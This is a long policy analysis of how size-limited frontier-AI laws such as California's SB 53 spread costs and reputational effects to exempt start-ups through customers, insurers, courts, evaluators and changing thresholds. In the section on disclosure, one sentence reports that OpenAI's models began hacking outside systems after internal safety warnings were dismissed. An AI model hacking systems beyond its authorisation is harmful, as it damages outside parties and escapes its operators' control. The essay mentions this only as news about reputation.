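Written requirements are easiest to find in procurement. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires independent assurance from "all suppliers providing AI Systems", which include chatbots and image generators. A supplier can either pay for an outside assessment against the AI section of Microsoft's requirements or submit a certificate for ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Microsoft's purchasing software checks a supplier's status before an order can go ahead. A supplier that does not complete new tasks within 90 days becomes non-compliant and risks removal from the payment system.

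The guide bases its requirements on the work and data involved, so a start-up with ten employees may need the same certificate as a company with ten thousand. But it isn't clear that SB 53 caused this. Microsoft has similar checks for suppliers that handle payment cards or host websites, and would probably have set some requirements for AI suppliers even without a frontier law. The scope is also different, since ISO 42001 covers a company's management of AI in general, while SB 53's framework covers catastrophic risk.

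A summary of SB 53 on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, suggests that businesses using AI consider contract terms that require developers to provide their transparency reports and safety frameworks. A covered developer can send the documents it has already published, but an exempt one would have to write them. A customer that put such a clause in its standard contract for AI suppliers could therefore extend the duty to produce these documents to exempt firms without meaning to.

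Government contracts can extend duties further down the supply chain. In June 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, proposed a clause for contracts in which a large language model processes government data. Its requirements would pass to developers, operators, integrators and service providers that may have no contract with the government themselves (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). A start-up that supplies one component to a main contractor could therefore have to comply.

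Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the proposal exempts language models embedded in common commercial products and caps liability. The law firm PilieroMazza says contractors could also meet their duty to check on suppliers by collecting signed statements from them instead of passing down the clause. A signed statement should cost a small supplier less to negotiate than a full set of contract terms. Because the clause deals mainly with protecting government data, it shows how a buyer can extend duties to small firms, but not that buyers are extending SB 53's duties.

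A supplier can refuse a customer's demand for documents, unlike a statutory duty, so the demand can cost it at most the profit on the business it would lose. If a contract would bring in $300,000 at a 20% margin, a start-up should spend no more than $60,000 on the paperwork to win it. But if the start-up declines, the customer may well buy from an incumbent that already has the documents, and the incumbent then gains from the rule even though the start-up has spent nothing.

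### Insurers and courts

An insurer can set conditions when a firm buys or renews a policy. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) insures AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that AIUC ties the price and availability of its insurance to audit results. AIUC's founder told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make firms take certain steps to get certified.

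Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that ElevenLabs, a voice AI company valued at $11 billion, was the first to obtain such a policy. AIUC's certification includes more than 5,000 simulated attacks. However, ElevenLabs is not a typical small firm, and it may have wanted the certificate mainly to reassure customers. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* gives buyer demand as the clearest reason for a vendor to seek certification. It also points out a conflict of interest, since AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. AIUC's founders reply that the company would lose money if it certified unsafe agents.

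Most insurers have not gone this far. An industry adviser interviewed by Andrews in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* could not confirm that AI governance was "yet a standardized or decisive underwriting criterion". He had seen insurers consider factors such as basic usage policies, staff training and data controls. A start-up could put these in place for far less than a frontier safety framework would cost.

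Some insurers are withdrawing coverage. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* reports that in January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies, introduced an exclusion for injury and damage attributable to generative AI. Other insurers have raised premiums or asked more questions. A firm can't remove an exclusion by writing a better safety framework. A company with billions in cash can pay an uninsured claim itself or set up its own insurance subsidiary, one of the responses Fenwick discusses, but a start-up usually can do neither. This advantage for large firms comes from insurers' reaction to losses they find hard to predict, not from the thresholds in AI rules.

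Courts would impose costs after someone suffers harm. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and common industry practice can serve as evidence. Brookings suggests that courts could use SB 53's standard for catastrophic risk to judge whether a developer was careful enough. A plaintiff suing an exempt developer could then use larger companies' frameworks to show what a careful developer does. The defendant could answer that its model was less capable, that it had far less money, or that the legislature deliberately excluded firms like it. This is a prediction, and judges may find those answers persuasive.

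A start-up with $5 million in assets can't pay a $500 million judgment, so the threat of one may affect its behaviour less than it would affect Google's. The start-up's insurers and larger customers have more to lose if a plaintiff sues them too, and they may therefore insist on precautions that it would not otherwise take.

### Terms set by model developers

Many AI start-ups build on a large developer's model, and that developer can change the terms of use. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) argues that a standard designed for the largest models "still impacts the startups that build on top of them". According to S&P Global, Engine also expected audit and transparency requirements in New York's RAISE Act to make it harder for start-ups to build AI products. Engine's argument is plausible, but it does not measure the effect in either source.

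The effect on prices should be tiny. If Anthropic passed a $10 million compliance bill on to its customers, their charges would rise by about 0.015%, since its revenue is running at about $67 billion a year. A start-up that spends $1 million a year on Anthropic's models would pay about $150 more.

Checks on access could burden exempt firms more. To avoid helping someone make a biological weapon, a developer may verify who its customers are, ask what they plan to do and block some requests. A biology start-up might spend weeks obtaining permission that a large drug company's lawyers could get in days. A developer that also sells finished products could use such checks to slow down a customer that competes with it. The start-up can limit this power by switching to another supplier or running an open-weight model on its own hardware.

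The leading developers' terms of use prohibited weapons work and cyberattacks before SB 53. But if a large frontier developer includes restrictions on customers in its published framework, the risk of a fine gives it more reason to enforce them.

A start-up can also lose access to a model when the government acts against the company that supplies it. Engine's *Startup News Digest 07/31/26* (2026) describes doubts about which tools start-ups could rely on after export controls affected Anthropic's models. Those controls were not part of a safety law limited to large developers, but an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could have a similar effect on every start-up that depends on the restricted model.

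### What private companies did after Sarbanes-Oxley

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act provides better evidence of how exempt organisations behave, because its main accounting duties apply only to public companies. Many private companies changed their practices anyway. The publication *CFO* reported a survey of 1,359 finance chiefs at private companies, in which 48% had adjusted their accounting and reporting since the new rules, though an adjustment could be as small as a change to payroll procedures. *Private cos. mull adopting Sarbanes-Oxley-type rules*, by Covaleski, describes a separate survey of 1,400 that found 58% adopting some of the Act's measures. The staffing firm Robert Half conducted both surveys.

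Fewer companies report effects when surveys ask more specific questions. In the survey reported by InformationWeek's *Snapshot*, the Act had affected 30% of companies in some way. About 19% of all the companies (64% of those affected) had improved how they documented and tested their controls, and about 6% (21% of those affected) had created an independent audit committee. The companies that had adopted these practices were larger and growing faster than the rest, as one would expect if firms prepare when they hope to go public.

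InformationWeek also reports that the law firm Foley & Lardner surveyed 68 private companies and nonprofits on why they had adopted the Act's principles. Respondents could give several reasons: 78% called the changes self-imposed, 52% cited board members and 35% cited outside auditors. The Journal of Accountancy noted that banks were also asking private borrowers for stronger internal controls before making loans.

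According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A New Report Sheds Light on Nonprofit-Accountability Practices* (2006), most nonprofits already followed some of the Act's provisions, either voluntarily or because of similar rules, but substantial numbers would have had to change their practices to meet others. If AI start-ups behave similarly, they will copy some parts of the large developers' frameworks and ignore others.

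Exempt organisations can also pay more, even without adopting any of the law's requirements, if they need the same scarce specialists as the firms it covers. *Regulatory Spillovers in Common Audit Markets* (Duguay, Minnis and Sutherland, 2019) found that this happened when public companies suddenly needed more auditing. Between 2003 and 2005, the share of private companies giving their banks financial reports examined or prepared by an outside accountant fell by 6.3 percentage points, or about 12%. More of them sent tax returns or their own figures instead.

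Nonprofits publish their accounting fees, so the researchers could compare fees at nonprofits whose auditors had begun checking public companies' internal controls with fees at those whose auditors had not. Fees in the first group rose by an extra 5.4%, more than doubling the usual increase. The effect was strongest for nonprofits whose financial year ended in December, just before auditors' busiest months, which supports the explanation that auditors were in short supply.

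The same thing could happen with AI evaluators. Engine notes that Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would require them every year for large developers. An exempt start-up that needed an evaluation to satisfy a customer would then compete with Google for the evaluator's time.

### Small banks and large-bank standards

Bank stress testing in the United States is a well-known example of regulators informally extending a rule. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required banks with more than $10 billion in assets to run stress tests, which estimate losses in a severe downturn. Three federal agencies announced in *Agencies Clarify Supervisory Expectations for Stress Testing by Community Banks* (OCC, 2012) that smaller banks did not have to run the tests required of large ones.

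Examiners often asked for some kind of test anyway. The consultancy Sageworks surveyed 180 banks and credit unions, 99% of them below the threshold. American Banker reported that nearly a third had felt pressure in their latest examinations to start or expand stress testing, while about 3% said examiners had required them to start. Biery (2016) adds in *GAO notes regulations’ trickle-down effects on smaller banks* that 58% were already running such tests. Sageworks had an interest in selling help with regulation, and its consultant acknowledged that small banks' tests were usually much narrower than large banks'.

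Examiners' discretion helps explain this. A representative of state bank supervisors told American Banker that examiners sometimes steered banks towards techniques they had seen work elsewhere. Jerome Powell of the Federal Reserve said rules would "trickle down" unless regulators took strong steps to prevent it.

In GAO's *Dodd-Frank Regulations*, small banks said examiners might hold them to large-bank standards "as a best practice". Regulators had not been able to quantify compliance costs, but they said small banks' profits did not appear to have fallen. Economic recovery could have hidden some of the cost.

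GAO also described a cap on the fees that large banks receive when customers pay by debit card. Banks with less than $10 billion in assets were exempt but feared that competition would lower their fees too. Their average fee fell from 45 cents to 43 cents when the cap took effect in late 2011, and was still 43 cents in 2014. The rule therefore seems to have had little effect on exempt banks' fees.

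Unlike banks, AI start-ups are not visited by a government examiner. Under current AI laws, large-company standards are more likely to reach them through customers, and a start-up can replace a customer more easily than a bank can replace its regulator. The banking experience would become much more relevant if a future AI agency supervised developers of every size and exempted small ones from only some duties.

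### Templates and cheaper evaluators

Published safety frameworks can also reduce a small firm's costs. Before SB 53, a start-up whose customer asked about catastrophic risk might have had to work out its own list of dangers, tests and warning signs. Now it can adapt the relevant parts of the frameworks that large frontier developers must publish. The Future Society allowed €360,000 for documentation and quality management. If published examples cut that cost by a quarter, a start-up would save €90,000.

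Public bodies also publish free guides, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for managing AI risk. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that existing frameworks can show insurers what to ask for. A start-up that has followed one of these frameworks could reuse its work for an insurer and a customer. In the same advice to founders, Mintz points to CalCompute, a state computing programme created by SB 53, as a source of infrastructure and guidance that could narrow the gap with dominant companies.

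A shared certificate can replace dozens of separate questionnaires. Suppose that answering one customer's questionnaire costs a start-up $4,000 in staff time, while a certificate costs $60,000 a year and reduces that to $1,000 per customer. The certificate saves $3,000 per customer, so it pays for itself at 20 customers. A start-up with 50 customers would save $90,000 a year, but one with five would be $45,000 worse off if all five insisted on the certificate. A shared certificate would then help a growing start-up and hurt one looking for its first few business customers.

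The supply of evaluators may grow as well. Zeltser names Schellman as the first accredited auditor for AIUC's standard, and Sensiba has since announced provisional accreditation. Duguay and colleagues found that the market for auditing nonprofits eventually became less concentrated, with an index of concentration falling by more than half within five years of Sarbanes-Oxley. The number of auditors with at least five nonprofit clients in the sample rose from 54 to 68. The researchers call these results descriptive, so the Act may not have caused all of the change. Still, the results suggest a shortage of specialists can be temporary.

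AI evaluation is at an earlier stage. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Start-ups could face several years of high prices before more evaluators enter the market.

Templates also save more on writing than on testing. A start-up can copy Google's description of a biological-weapons test in an afternoon, but it still needs specialists to run the test. If it promises customers the same tests and doesn't perform them, it may breach its contract. The savings are greatest for policies, reporting procedures and record-keeping, which a small firm can realistically manage.

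### Measuring the net effect

For most start-ups, the extra cost of SB 53 is probably small so far. The documented demands on them mostly concern data protection and general AI management, and such demands have been tied directly to SB 53 only in advice. The burden is likely to be heavier for firms that have few customers and sell to large businesses or governments.

Researchers could get better evidence by asking exempt AI start-ups what they spent on compliance each year before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and whether a law, customer, investor or insurer prompted each expense. They could then compare start-ups that sell to large businesses with similar ones that sell to consumers. If spending rose much more among those selling to large businesses, and the new expenses matched SB 53's duties, that would point to pressure from customers. If the cost of completing each framework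 or questionnaire fell, that would show that templates were helping.

Procurement records could show effects on competition that spending figures don't show. A start-up that spends nothing on compliance may look unburdened in a survey even if it has lost half its potential customers. Researchers would need to know how often buyers ask for a safety framework, how often a small bidder drops out or loses because it lacks one, and who wins the contract instead.

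Researchers could repeat Duguay and colleagues' test with the Illinois audits due in 2028. Starting before the requirement takes effect, they could compare the prices and waiting times of evaluators that take on covered developers with those of evaluators that don't. If the first group's exempt clients faced sharp increases, the law would be raising small firms' costs through a shortage of evaluators. Tracking prices for at least five years would show whether new evaluators eventually made testing cheaper than it was before.

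## Whether being regulated improves a developer's reputation

A hospital that wants to buy an AI system can't easily test it for hidden dangers, so it looks for signs that someone competent already has. A law that covers only the largest developers may provide those signs, because legislators have identified these companies as important, auditors examine their records, and officials meet them regularly. Customers who rely on such signs would favour a covered developer over an exempt rival, even if the rival's model were equally safe.

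At the White House signing of a voluntary safety accord in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "Safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). 虎嗅网 applies the idea to Anthropic, arguing that once a statute defines the tests and reports that count as safe practice, purchasing departments can copy the definitions into their tenders. That would favour a company that has worked this way for years.

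### When buyers can learn from a certificate

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 when people should believe a sign of quality, or signal. In his model, employers can't observe a job applicant's ability, and a degree teaches nothing useful. Employers can still infer ability from a degree if able applicants find it much easier to earn one, because less able applicants then won't find the higher wage worth the effort.

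The same reasoning applies to a safety certificate. Let B be the extra profit a developer earns when customers believe it is careful. Passing an outside evaluation costs a careful developer C₁. It costs a careless developer C₂, which includes repairing its model first. Only careful developers seek the certificate if:

C₁ < B < C₂

Suppose a certificate is worth $8 million to a developer, and getting it costs a careful developer $2 million and a careless one $15 million. The careful developer gains $6 million by getting it and the careless one would lose $7 million, so customers can trust any developer that has it. If it cost the careless developer only $3 million, both would get it and customers would learn nothing from it. Writing a safety framework is closer to this second case, since an impressive document costs a careless developer about as much to produce as it costs a careful one.

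When a law imposes the same duty on every large developer, meeting that duty no longer signals that a developer is more careful than the others, because none of them has a choice. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic must all publish frameworks under SB 53, so a customer who wants to know which is most careful would have to read all three and judge their quality.

A demanding rule can still raise the reputation of covered developers as a group. If a careless developer must spend $15 million repairing its model to pass a required evaluation, the model becomes safer, and customers have a reason to prefer it to an untested one. The advantage over exempt rivals should therefore be larger under the FRONTIER Act, which requires outside reviews, than under SB 53, which does not.

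A small developer can respond by volunteering for an evaluation, but the cost is a larger share of its sales than of a large developer's. If customers' trust adds profit equal to a share v of sales S, an evaluation that costs C pays for itself when v × S > C. The Future Society estimates the cost at €101,000, so if v is 2%, a developer needs sales of about €5 million to recover it. A careful start-up with sales of €1 million would lose money on an evaluation, so customers would be wrong to take its decision to go without one as a sign of carelessness.

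An exempt company that voluntarily publishes a framework also finds it harder to make that framework binding. California can't fine the company under SB 53 for ignoring the framework, so a customer who wants to rely on it would have to write it into the contract.

### British companies that kept their audits

A 2004 change in British rules created a nearly ideal test of Spence's theory by making audits optional for small private companies that had been legally required to have them. Lennox and Pittman studied 5,139 of these companies in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*. Lennox reports in ISCA's *Voluntary Versus Mandatory audits*, an article for Singapore's accountants, that 3,440 kept the audit in the first year and 1,699 dropped it.

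Credit ratings improved for the companies that kept the audit, even after the researchers allowed for changes in size and performance. Auditors had checked these companies' accounts in both years, so lenders had no more assurance than before. But lenders now knew that the companies had chosen to pay for the audit. Ratings fell for the companies that dropped it, though the researchers can't tell how much of the fall came from the bad signal and how much from the loss of assurance.

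The mandate had hidden from lenders a real difference in attitude between the two groups. In 2003, when audits were still compulsory, companies that later kept the audit paid an average of £5,680 for it, compared with £4,270 for those that later dropped it. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for company size.

This counts in favour of a size-limited rule for AI. If a law required every developer to undergo evaluation, a careful start-up would pay for one and look no different from its careless competitors. An exemption lets it stand out by choosing to be evaluated. But most British companies could afford a voluntary audit because it cost them a few thousand pounds, roughly a twentieth of The Future Society's figure for an AI evaluation.

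An exempt company can also hurt its reputation by choosing not to comply voluntarily. After Britain raised its audit threshold, the credit agency Graydon warned that companies giving up their audits risked weaker ratings and less credit, according to Accountancy Age's *‘Unaudited accounts risk credit rating and wider economy’* (2016). An exempt AI developer might face similar suspicion if most of its rivals of the same size volunteered.

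### Companies that fought official labels

If official attention were valuable in itself, companies should welcome it. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let a panel of regulators, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, designate insurers and lenders whose distress could threaten the American economy. Designated companies came under Federal Reserve supervision and faced stricter capital requirements, which limit how much of its money a company can pay out or put at risk.

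MetLife, the largest American life insurer, sued to remove the label and won in March 2016. Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled that the council had failed to assess how vulnerable MetLife was to distress and ignored the costs of designation. MetLife's shares rose 5.3% on the day of the decision, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016). One analyst thought the ruling might free $2.5 billion or more for shareholders. Investors evidently valued being freed from capital rules more than any prestige the label brought.

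GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, shed its designation more slowly. It accepted the designation in 2013, then cut its assets by more than half and stopped lending to American consumers. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016) removed the designation in June 2016. GE Capital's chief executive, Keith Sherin, described a successful plan to "shrink the company and reduce our risk profile" in American Banker's *GE Capital Asks Regulators to Rescind SIFI Label*. However, General Electric was leaving most of the finance business, so the designation was probably not the only reason GE Capital shrank.

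The insurer AIG at first behaved as the reputation argument predicts. Its chief executive had welcomed designation for more than a year before it came, according to PropertyCasualty360's *AIG Won't Fight Systemically Important Label* (2013), while Prudential Financial planned to contest its own. AIG had needed a $182 billion government bailout in 2008, so visible supervision may have reassured its customers more than it would have reassured MetLife's. But Insurance Journal's *AIG CEO Hancock Sees Opportunity in MetLife Systemic Risk Win* (2016) reports that by 2016 a new chief executive, Peter Hancock, saw an opportunity in MetLife's victory and pointed out that AIG had shrunk too. The council released AIG from designation in September 2017.

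In these cases, a gain in reputation would have to be large to outweigh the burden of regulation, because capital rules can tie up billions of dollars. SB 53's duties cost far less, so a much smaller gain would make coverage worthwhile.

Technology companies have resisted the "gatekeeper" label, which the EU's Digital Markets Act gives to the largest platforms. Gatekeepers must treat business users and competitors fairly. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, argued that designating it could protect dominant companies from newer competitors, according to Silicon UK's *TikTok Parent Loses Bid To Avoid EU ‘Gatekeeper’ Label*. The EU's General Court ruled in 2024 that ByteDance had not sufficiently supported its arguments, and the company appealed.

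Meta accepted the gatekeeper label for Facebook but contested it for Messenger and Marketplace, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *General Court partially annuls Meta’s designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA*. In June 2026 the General Court sided with Meta only on Marketplace. The European Commission had withdrawn that designation the year before, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta wins Marketplace DMA challenge* (2026). A month after the Meta ruling, Apple lost its challenges over the App Store and its iPhone operating system.

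Customers don't choose a phone because its maker has market power, so a gatekeeper has little reason to advertise its status. The label "large frontier developer" is more mixed, because it implies that the company's models might cause a catastrophe but also that the company has taken precautions.

### Whether a label makes borrowing cheaper

Banks have one clear way to profit from being officially designated as important. Lenders charge a bank less interest if they think the government would rescue it, and publishing a list of systemically important banks might strengthen that expectation. The banks on the list would then have a subsidy that small competitors lack.

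Researchers often measure the effect with credit default swaps, contracts that compensate a lender if a borrower defaults. The yearly price of this protection, called the spread, goes up as the borrower looks riskier. Deen and Dimitrov (2026), in *Systemic at Home*, model the spread of a bank that lenders consider too big to fail as:

spread = π × p × L

Here p is the probability of default, L is the share of the loan that lenders would lose, and π is the probability that no rescue comes, relative to an otherwise similar smaller bank. A π of 1 means lenders expect no special help. If π is 0.7, a bank whose risk would justify a spread of 1% pays 0.7%.

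Deen and Dimitrov applied the model to 32 large European banks from 2008 to 2024. Banks with assets worth more than half of their home country's yearly output had spreads about 30% lower than comparable banks. Being on the official list of global systemically important banks made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for each bank's health and its home government's finances. Banks on the list tend to be based in countries with strong public finances, which made being listed look valuable in simpler comparisons. *The influence of systemic importance indicators on banks’ credit default swap spreads* likewise concludes that investors pay more attention to a bank's assets than to its designation.

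A heavier designation can even raise a bank's borrowing costs temporarily. *The market impact of systemic risk capital surcharges* (Gündüz, 2020) examines 24 occasions between 2013 and 2017 when regulators changed a bank's level of extra capital, or added it to or removed it from the list. Spreads rose after a move to a higher level, then fell back between 30 and 60 days after the announcement.

Two studies suggest the opposite. Puente-Moncayo's *What Can Volatility Smiles Tell Us About the Too-Big-to-Fail Problem* uses option prices and finds that the risk of extreme losses rose after the crisis across American banks, except those that the Dodd-Frank Act designated. The paper attributes this exception to the government having given investors a list of banks it considered too big to fail. Kathryn Dewenter and Leigh Riddick report in *What's the Value of a TBTF Guaranty?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog,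 2015) that shares in nine insurers gained an average of 11.7%, or $17.2 billion in total, over eight announcements leading up to their designation.

The insurers' gain is hard to attribute to the label alone. The first of the eight announcements was the AIG bailout, which showed investors that a government would rescue an insurer. Dewenter and Riddick also found that returns on the insurers' bonds fell by 2.5%, although a rescue would protect bondholders. MetLife's shares also rose when the company lost the label.

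A similar subsidy in AI would be worth far more than compliance costs. If a developer owed $50 billion at a spread of 2%, a 30% reduction in the spread would save it $300 million a year. But SB 53 and the EU AI Act don't promise to rescue developers. A government might still rescue a failing AI company because its armed forces or banks depended on it, and lenders might anticipate this. Judging by the European banks, lenders would look at how much damage the failure would do, not at whether the company was above a coverage threshold, so repealing the AI law would leave the subsidy in place.

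### Who signed the European code

AI developers of any size can choose to signal that they intend to comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice for general-purpose models. The code, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and much smaller companies such as Pleias, LINAGORA and Dweve. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

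Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta must still obey the Act. One of the richest covered developers evidently did not think the reputational benefit of signing was worth the commitments.

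The safety chapter is meant for developers of systemic-risk models, but others may opt in. In its *General FAQ* (2025), the European Commission asks those who do to specify which of their models they will apply it to. British companies had a similar choice over their audits. Opting in lets a small developer publicly accept the same standard as Google.

Signing is a weak signal, though, because a careless developer can sign without changing much at first. The Commission said it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and signatories may withdraw at any time. Reputation is also only one motive for signing. According to the FAQ, signatories will benefit from "increased trust from the Commission and other stakeholders", while non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A start-up with one lawyer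 might sign just to avoid those requests. Bertuzzi (2025) also reports, in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, that signatories expected smaller fines.

### The White House accord and resident evaluators

The accord of September 2026 is a purer example of developers using contact with government as a sign of good standing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", while *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls it nonbinding. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*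 (Stan, 2026) reports January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

A customer can't use the accord to choose among the six, because developers with very different views of the danger signed the same document. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord does separate the six from everyone else, since no start-up took part. But that advantage doesn't come from a statutory threshold, because the White House chose the participants and could have done so without any AI law.

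Governments can also extend such invitations to more companies. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that the number of companies making voluntary safety commitments rose from seven to fifteen in about two months. The newcomers benefited from joining, but membership became less exclusive, which was slightly worse for the original seven.

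Resident evaluators are a stronger signal than either document. According to 虎嗅网, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has staff working inside Anthropic with access to its hardware and internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) gives METR's six staff the right to publish reports that Anthropic can redact narrowly but not veto. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

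In Spence's terms, a careless developer would find this signal hard to send, because an evaluator working in its offices may find something embarrassing and publish it. Customers can learn more from a company's willingness to be examined when the company has less control over the report. No AI statute required Anthropic or OpenAI to go this far. If Congress made resident evaluators compulsory for all large developers, the two companies would lose much of the distinction they gained by volunteering.

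Small developers can't easily match large developers' evaluation teams. A laboratory with 30 staff may be unable to employ six evaluators, and qualified evaluators are scarce. This kind of reputation therefore favours large companies, but mainly because of their money and fame, and exempting small developers from the rules neither creates nor removes that advantage.

### Whether safety credentials win customers

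虎嗅网 cites market shares to support its argument about Anthropic's safety brand. In June 2026, Anthropic had 41% of the market for business AI subscriptions and OpenAI had 39.5%. In business use of AI for programming, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic's share at 54% and OpenAI's at 21%.

These figures don't show why customers chose Anthropic. They may have preferred its models' programming ability, its prices or its availability through their existing cloud supplier. The figures are even weaker evidence about the effect of coverage, because SB 53 covers both companies and so can't explain the gap between them.

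Purchasing records would be more informative. A large buyer that scores tenders could compare bids with similar prices and test results to see whether those with an outside evaluation won more often. If they did, the buyer could check whether small bidders with an evaluation did as well as large ones. An exempt start-up that volunteered for an evaluation could gain any advantage that comes from the evaluation itself, but not one that comes from being a supervised company.

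A reputation for safety can lose a company government business. In February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. According to 虎嗅网, the government responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelling the company a supply-chain risk. In May, the Pentagon signed agreements for its classified networks with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and the much younger Reflection AI. Anthropic won its lawsuit in August, but 虎嗅网 says the verdict could not restore the contracts, customers and reputation the company had lost.

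### When disclosure hurts the company that discloses

Being covered by the rules can damage a developer's reputation by forcing it to publish bad news. Suppose a covered developer and an exempt one each have four serious incidents in a year, and only the covered one must disclose them. A buyer who searches for both will find four incidents for the covered developer and none for the exempt one. A buyer who knows the rule would ignore the exempt developer's silence, but many buyers won't know it.

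OpenAI and Anthropic both received unwelcome publicity on the day of the White House accord. The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Basu, reports on Anthropic's leaked share prospectus revealed that the company had warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Neither disclosure resulted from an AI safety law. The *Times* story shows that a large developer's failures can become public without a compulsory report, so requiring one does less additional harm to the developer's reputation.

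The prospectus did no obvious damage to Anthropic's reputation either. Some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in October, but 虎嗅网 attributes this to slower growth and a high price relative to sales. Investors in an AI company may already assume that its products are dangerous. A hospital reading about a specific failure in a medical model might react more strongly.

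Laws differ in how much they let an exempt rival keep private. Under SB 53, smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the reports go to a state agency instead of directly to customers. The published risk reports in Anthropic's proposal would be more visible, but exempt developers would not have to write them. A customer who wanted to know about a smaller developer's failures would have to ask for that information.

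## Whether the thresholds come to cover smaller firms over time

A start-up that is exempt in 2026 could be covered in 2030 even if its position relative to its rivals has not improved. Threshold drift, a change over time in which firms a threshold covers, can happen in three ways. Legislators can change the figure, as California did before it passed SB 53. More firms can exceed an unchanged figure as computing gets cheaper, training runs get larger and inflation raises sales. Or a later law can remove the exemption.

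A threshold that nobody updates usually covers more firms each year, though an update could raise or lower it. Losing the exemption would be the worst outcome for a start-up, because it would have to comply before its sales could cover the cost.

### How legislators have rewritten the figures

The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. No model on the market had reached it at the time, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. State laws still use that compute figure, but legislators have repeatedly changed the financial tests that go with it.

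| Date | Text | Who would have the main duties | Change in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train | Starting point |
| Early July 2025 | SB 53, draft | Developers above 10^26 operations | Wider |
| Mid-July 2025 | SB 53, committee amendments | The same, if revenue exceeds $100 million a year | Narrower |
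| September 2025 | SB 53, final text | The same, if revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Narrower for the main duties |
| March 2026 | New York RAISE Act, amended | As in SB 53 | Mostly narrower |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, federal draft | As in SB 53 | None |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, large tier | Developers above 10^26 operations with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Wider for well-funded start-ups, narrower for firms that spend little |

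Two changes in about two months narrowed SB 53 to larger developers. The July draft covered anyone who had trained a large enough model, whatever their revenue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then added a $100 million revenue test "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups" (*SB 53*, 2025). The committee's September analysis lists the increase to $500 million among several concessions to opponents, along with a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

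The September text also gave some small developers new duties. The July text placed every duty on "large developers", so after the committee added its revenue test, a company with $50 million in revenue would have had no duties. Under the final law, that company must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents if it trains a frontier model.

New York's changes are harder to classify. The original RAISE Act covered models whose computing cost more than $100 million, as well as distilled models. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that coverage of smaller models began at a cost of $5 million. The March 2026 amendments removed both provisions and adopted California's language. A start-up that distils a frontier model for $6 million is no longer at risk of coverage, but one that spends $60 million training a model above 10^26 operations now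 has the lighter duties, which it would have escaped under the old cost test.

Anthropic's suggestions have moved in the same direction as California's law. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) suggested two possible thresholds, about $100 million in yearly revenue or about $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending, and asked for start-ups' views. By June 2026, Anthropic had raised the revenue figure to $500 million, counted only AI revenue, and dropped capital spending from the other test. A developer with $300 million in AI revenue and a modest research budget would have met the 2025 revenue threshold but not the 2026 one. However, the June proposal's low compute threshold would tend to cover more developers.

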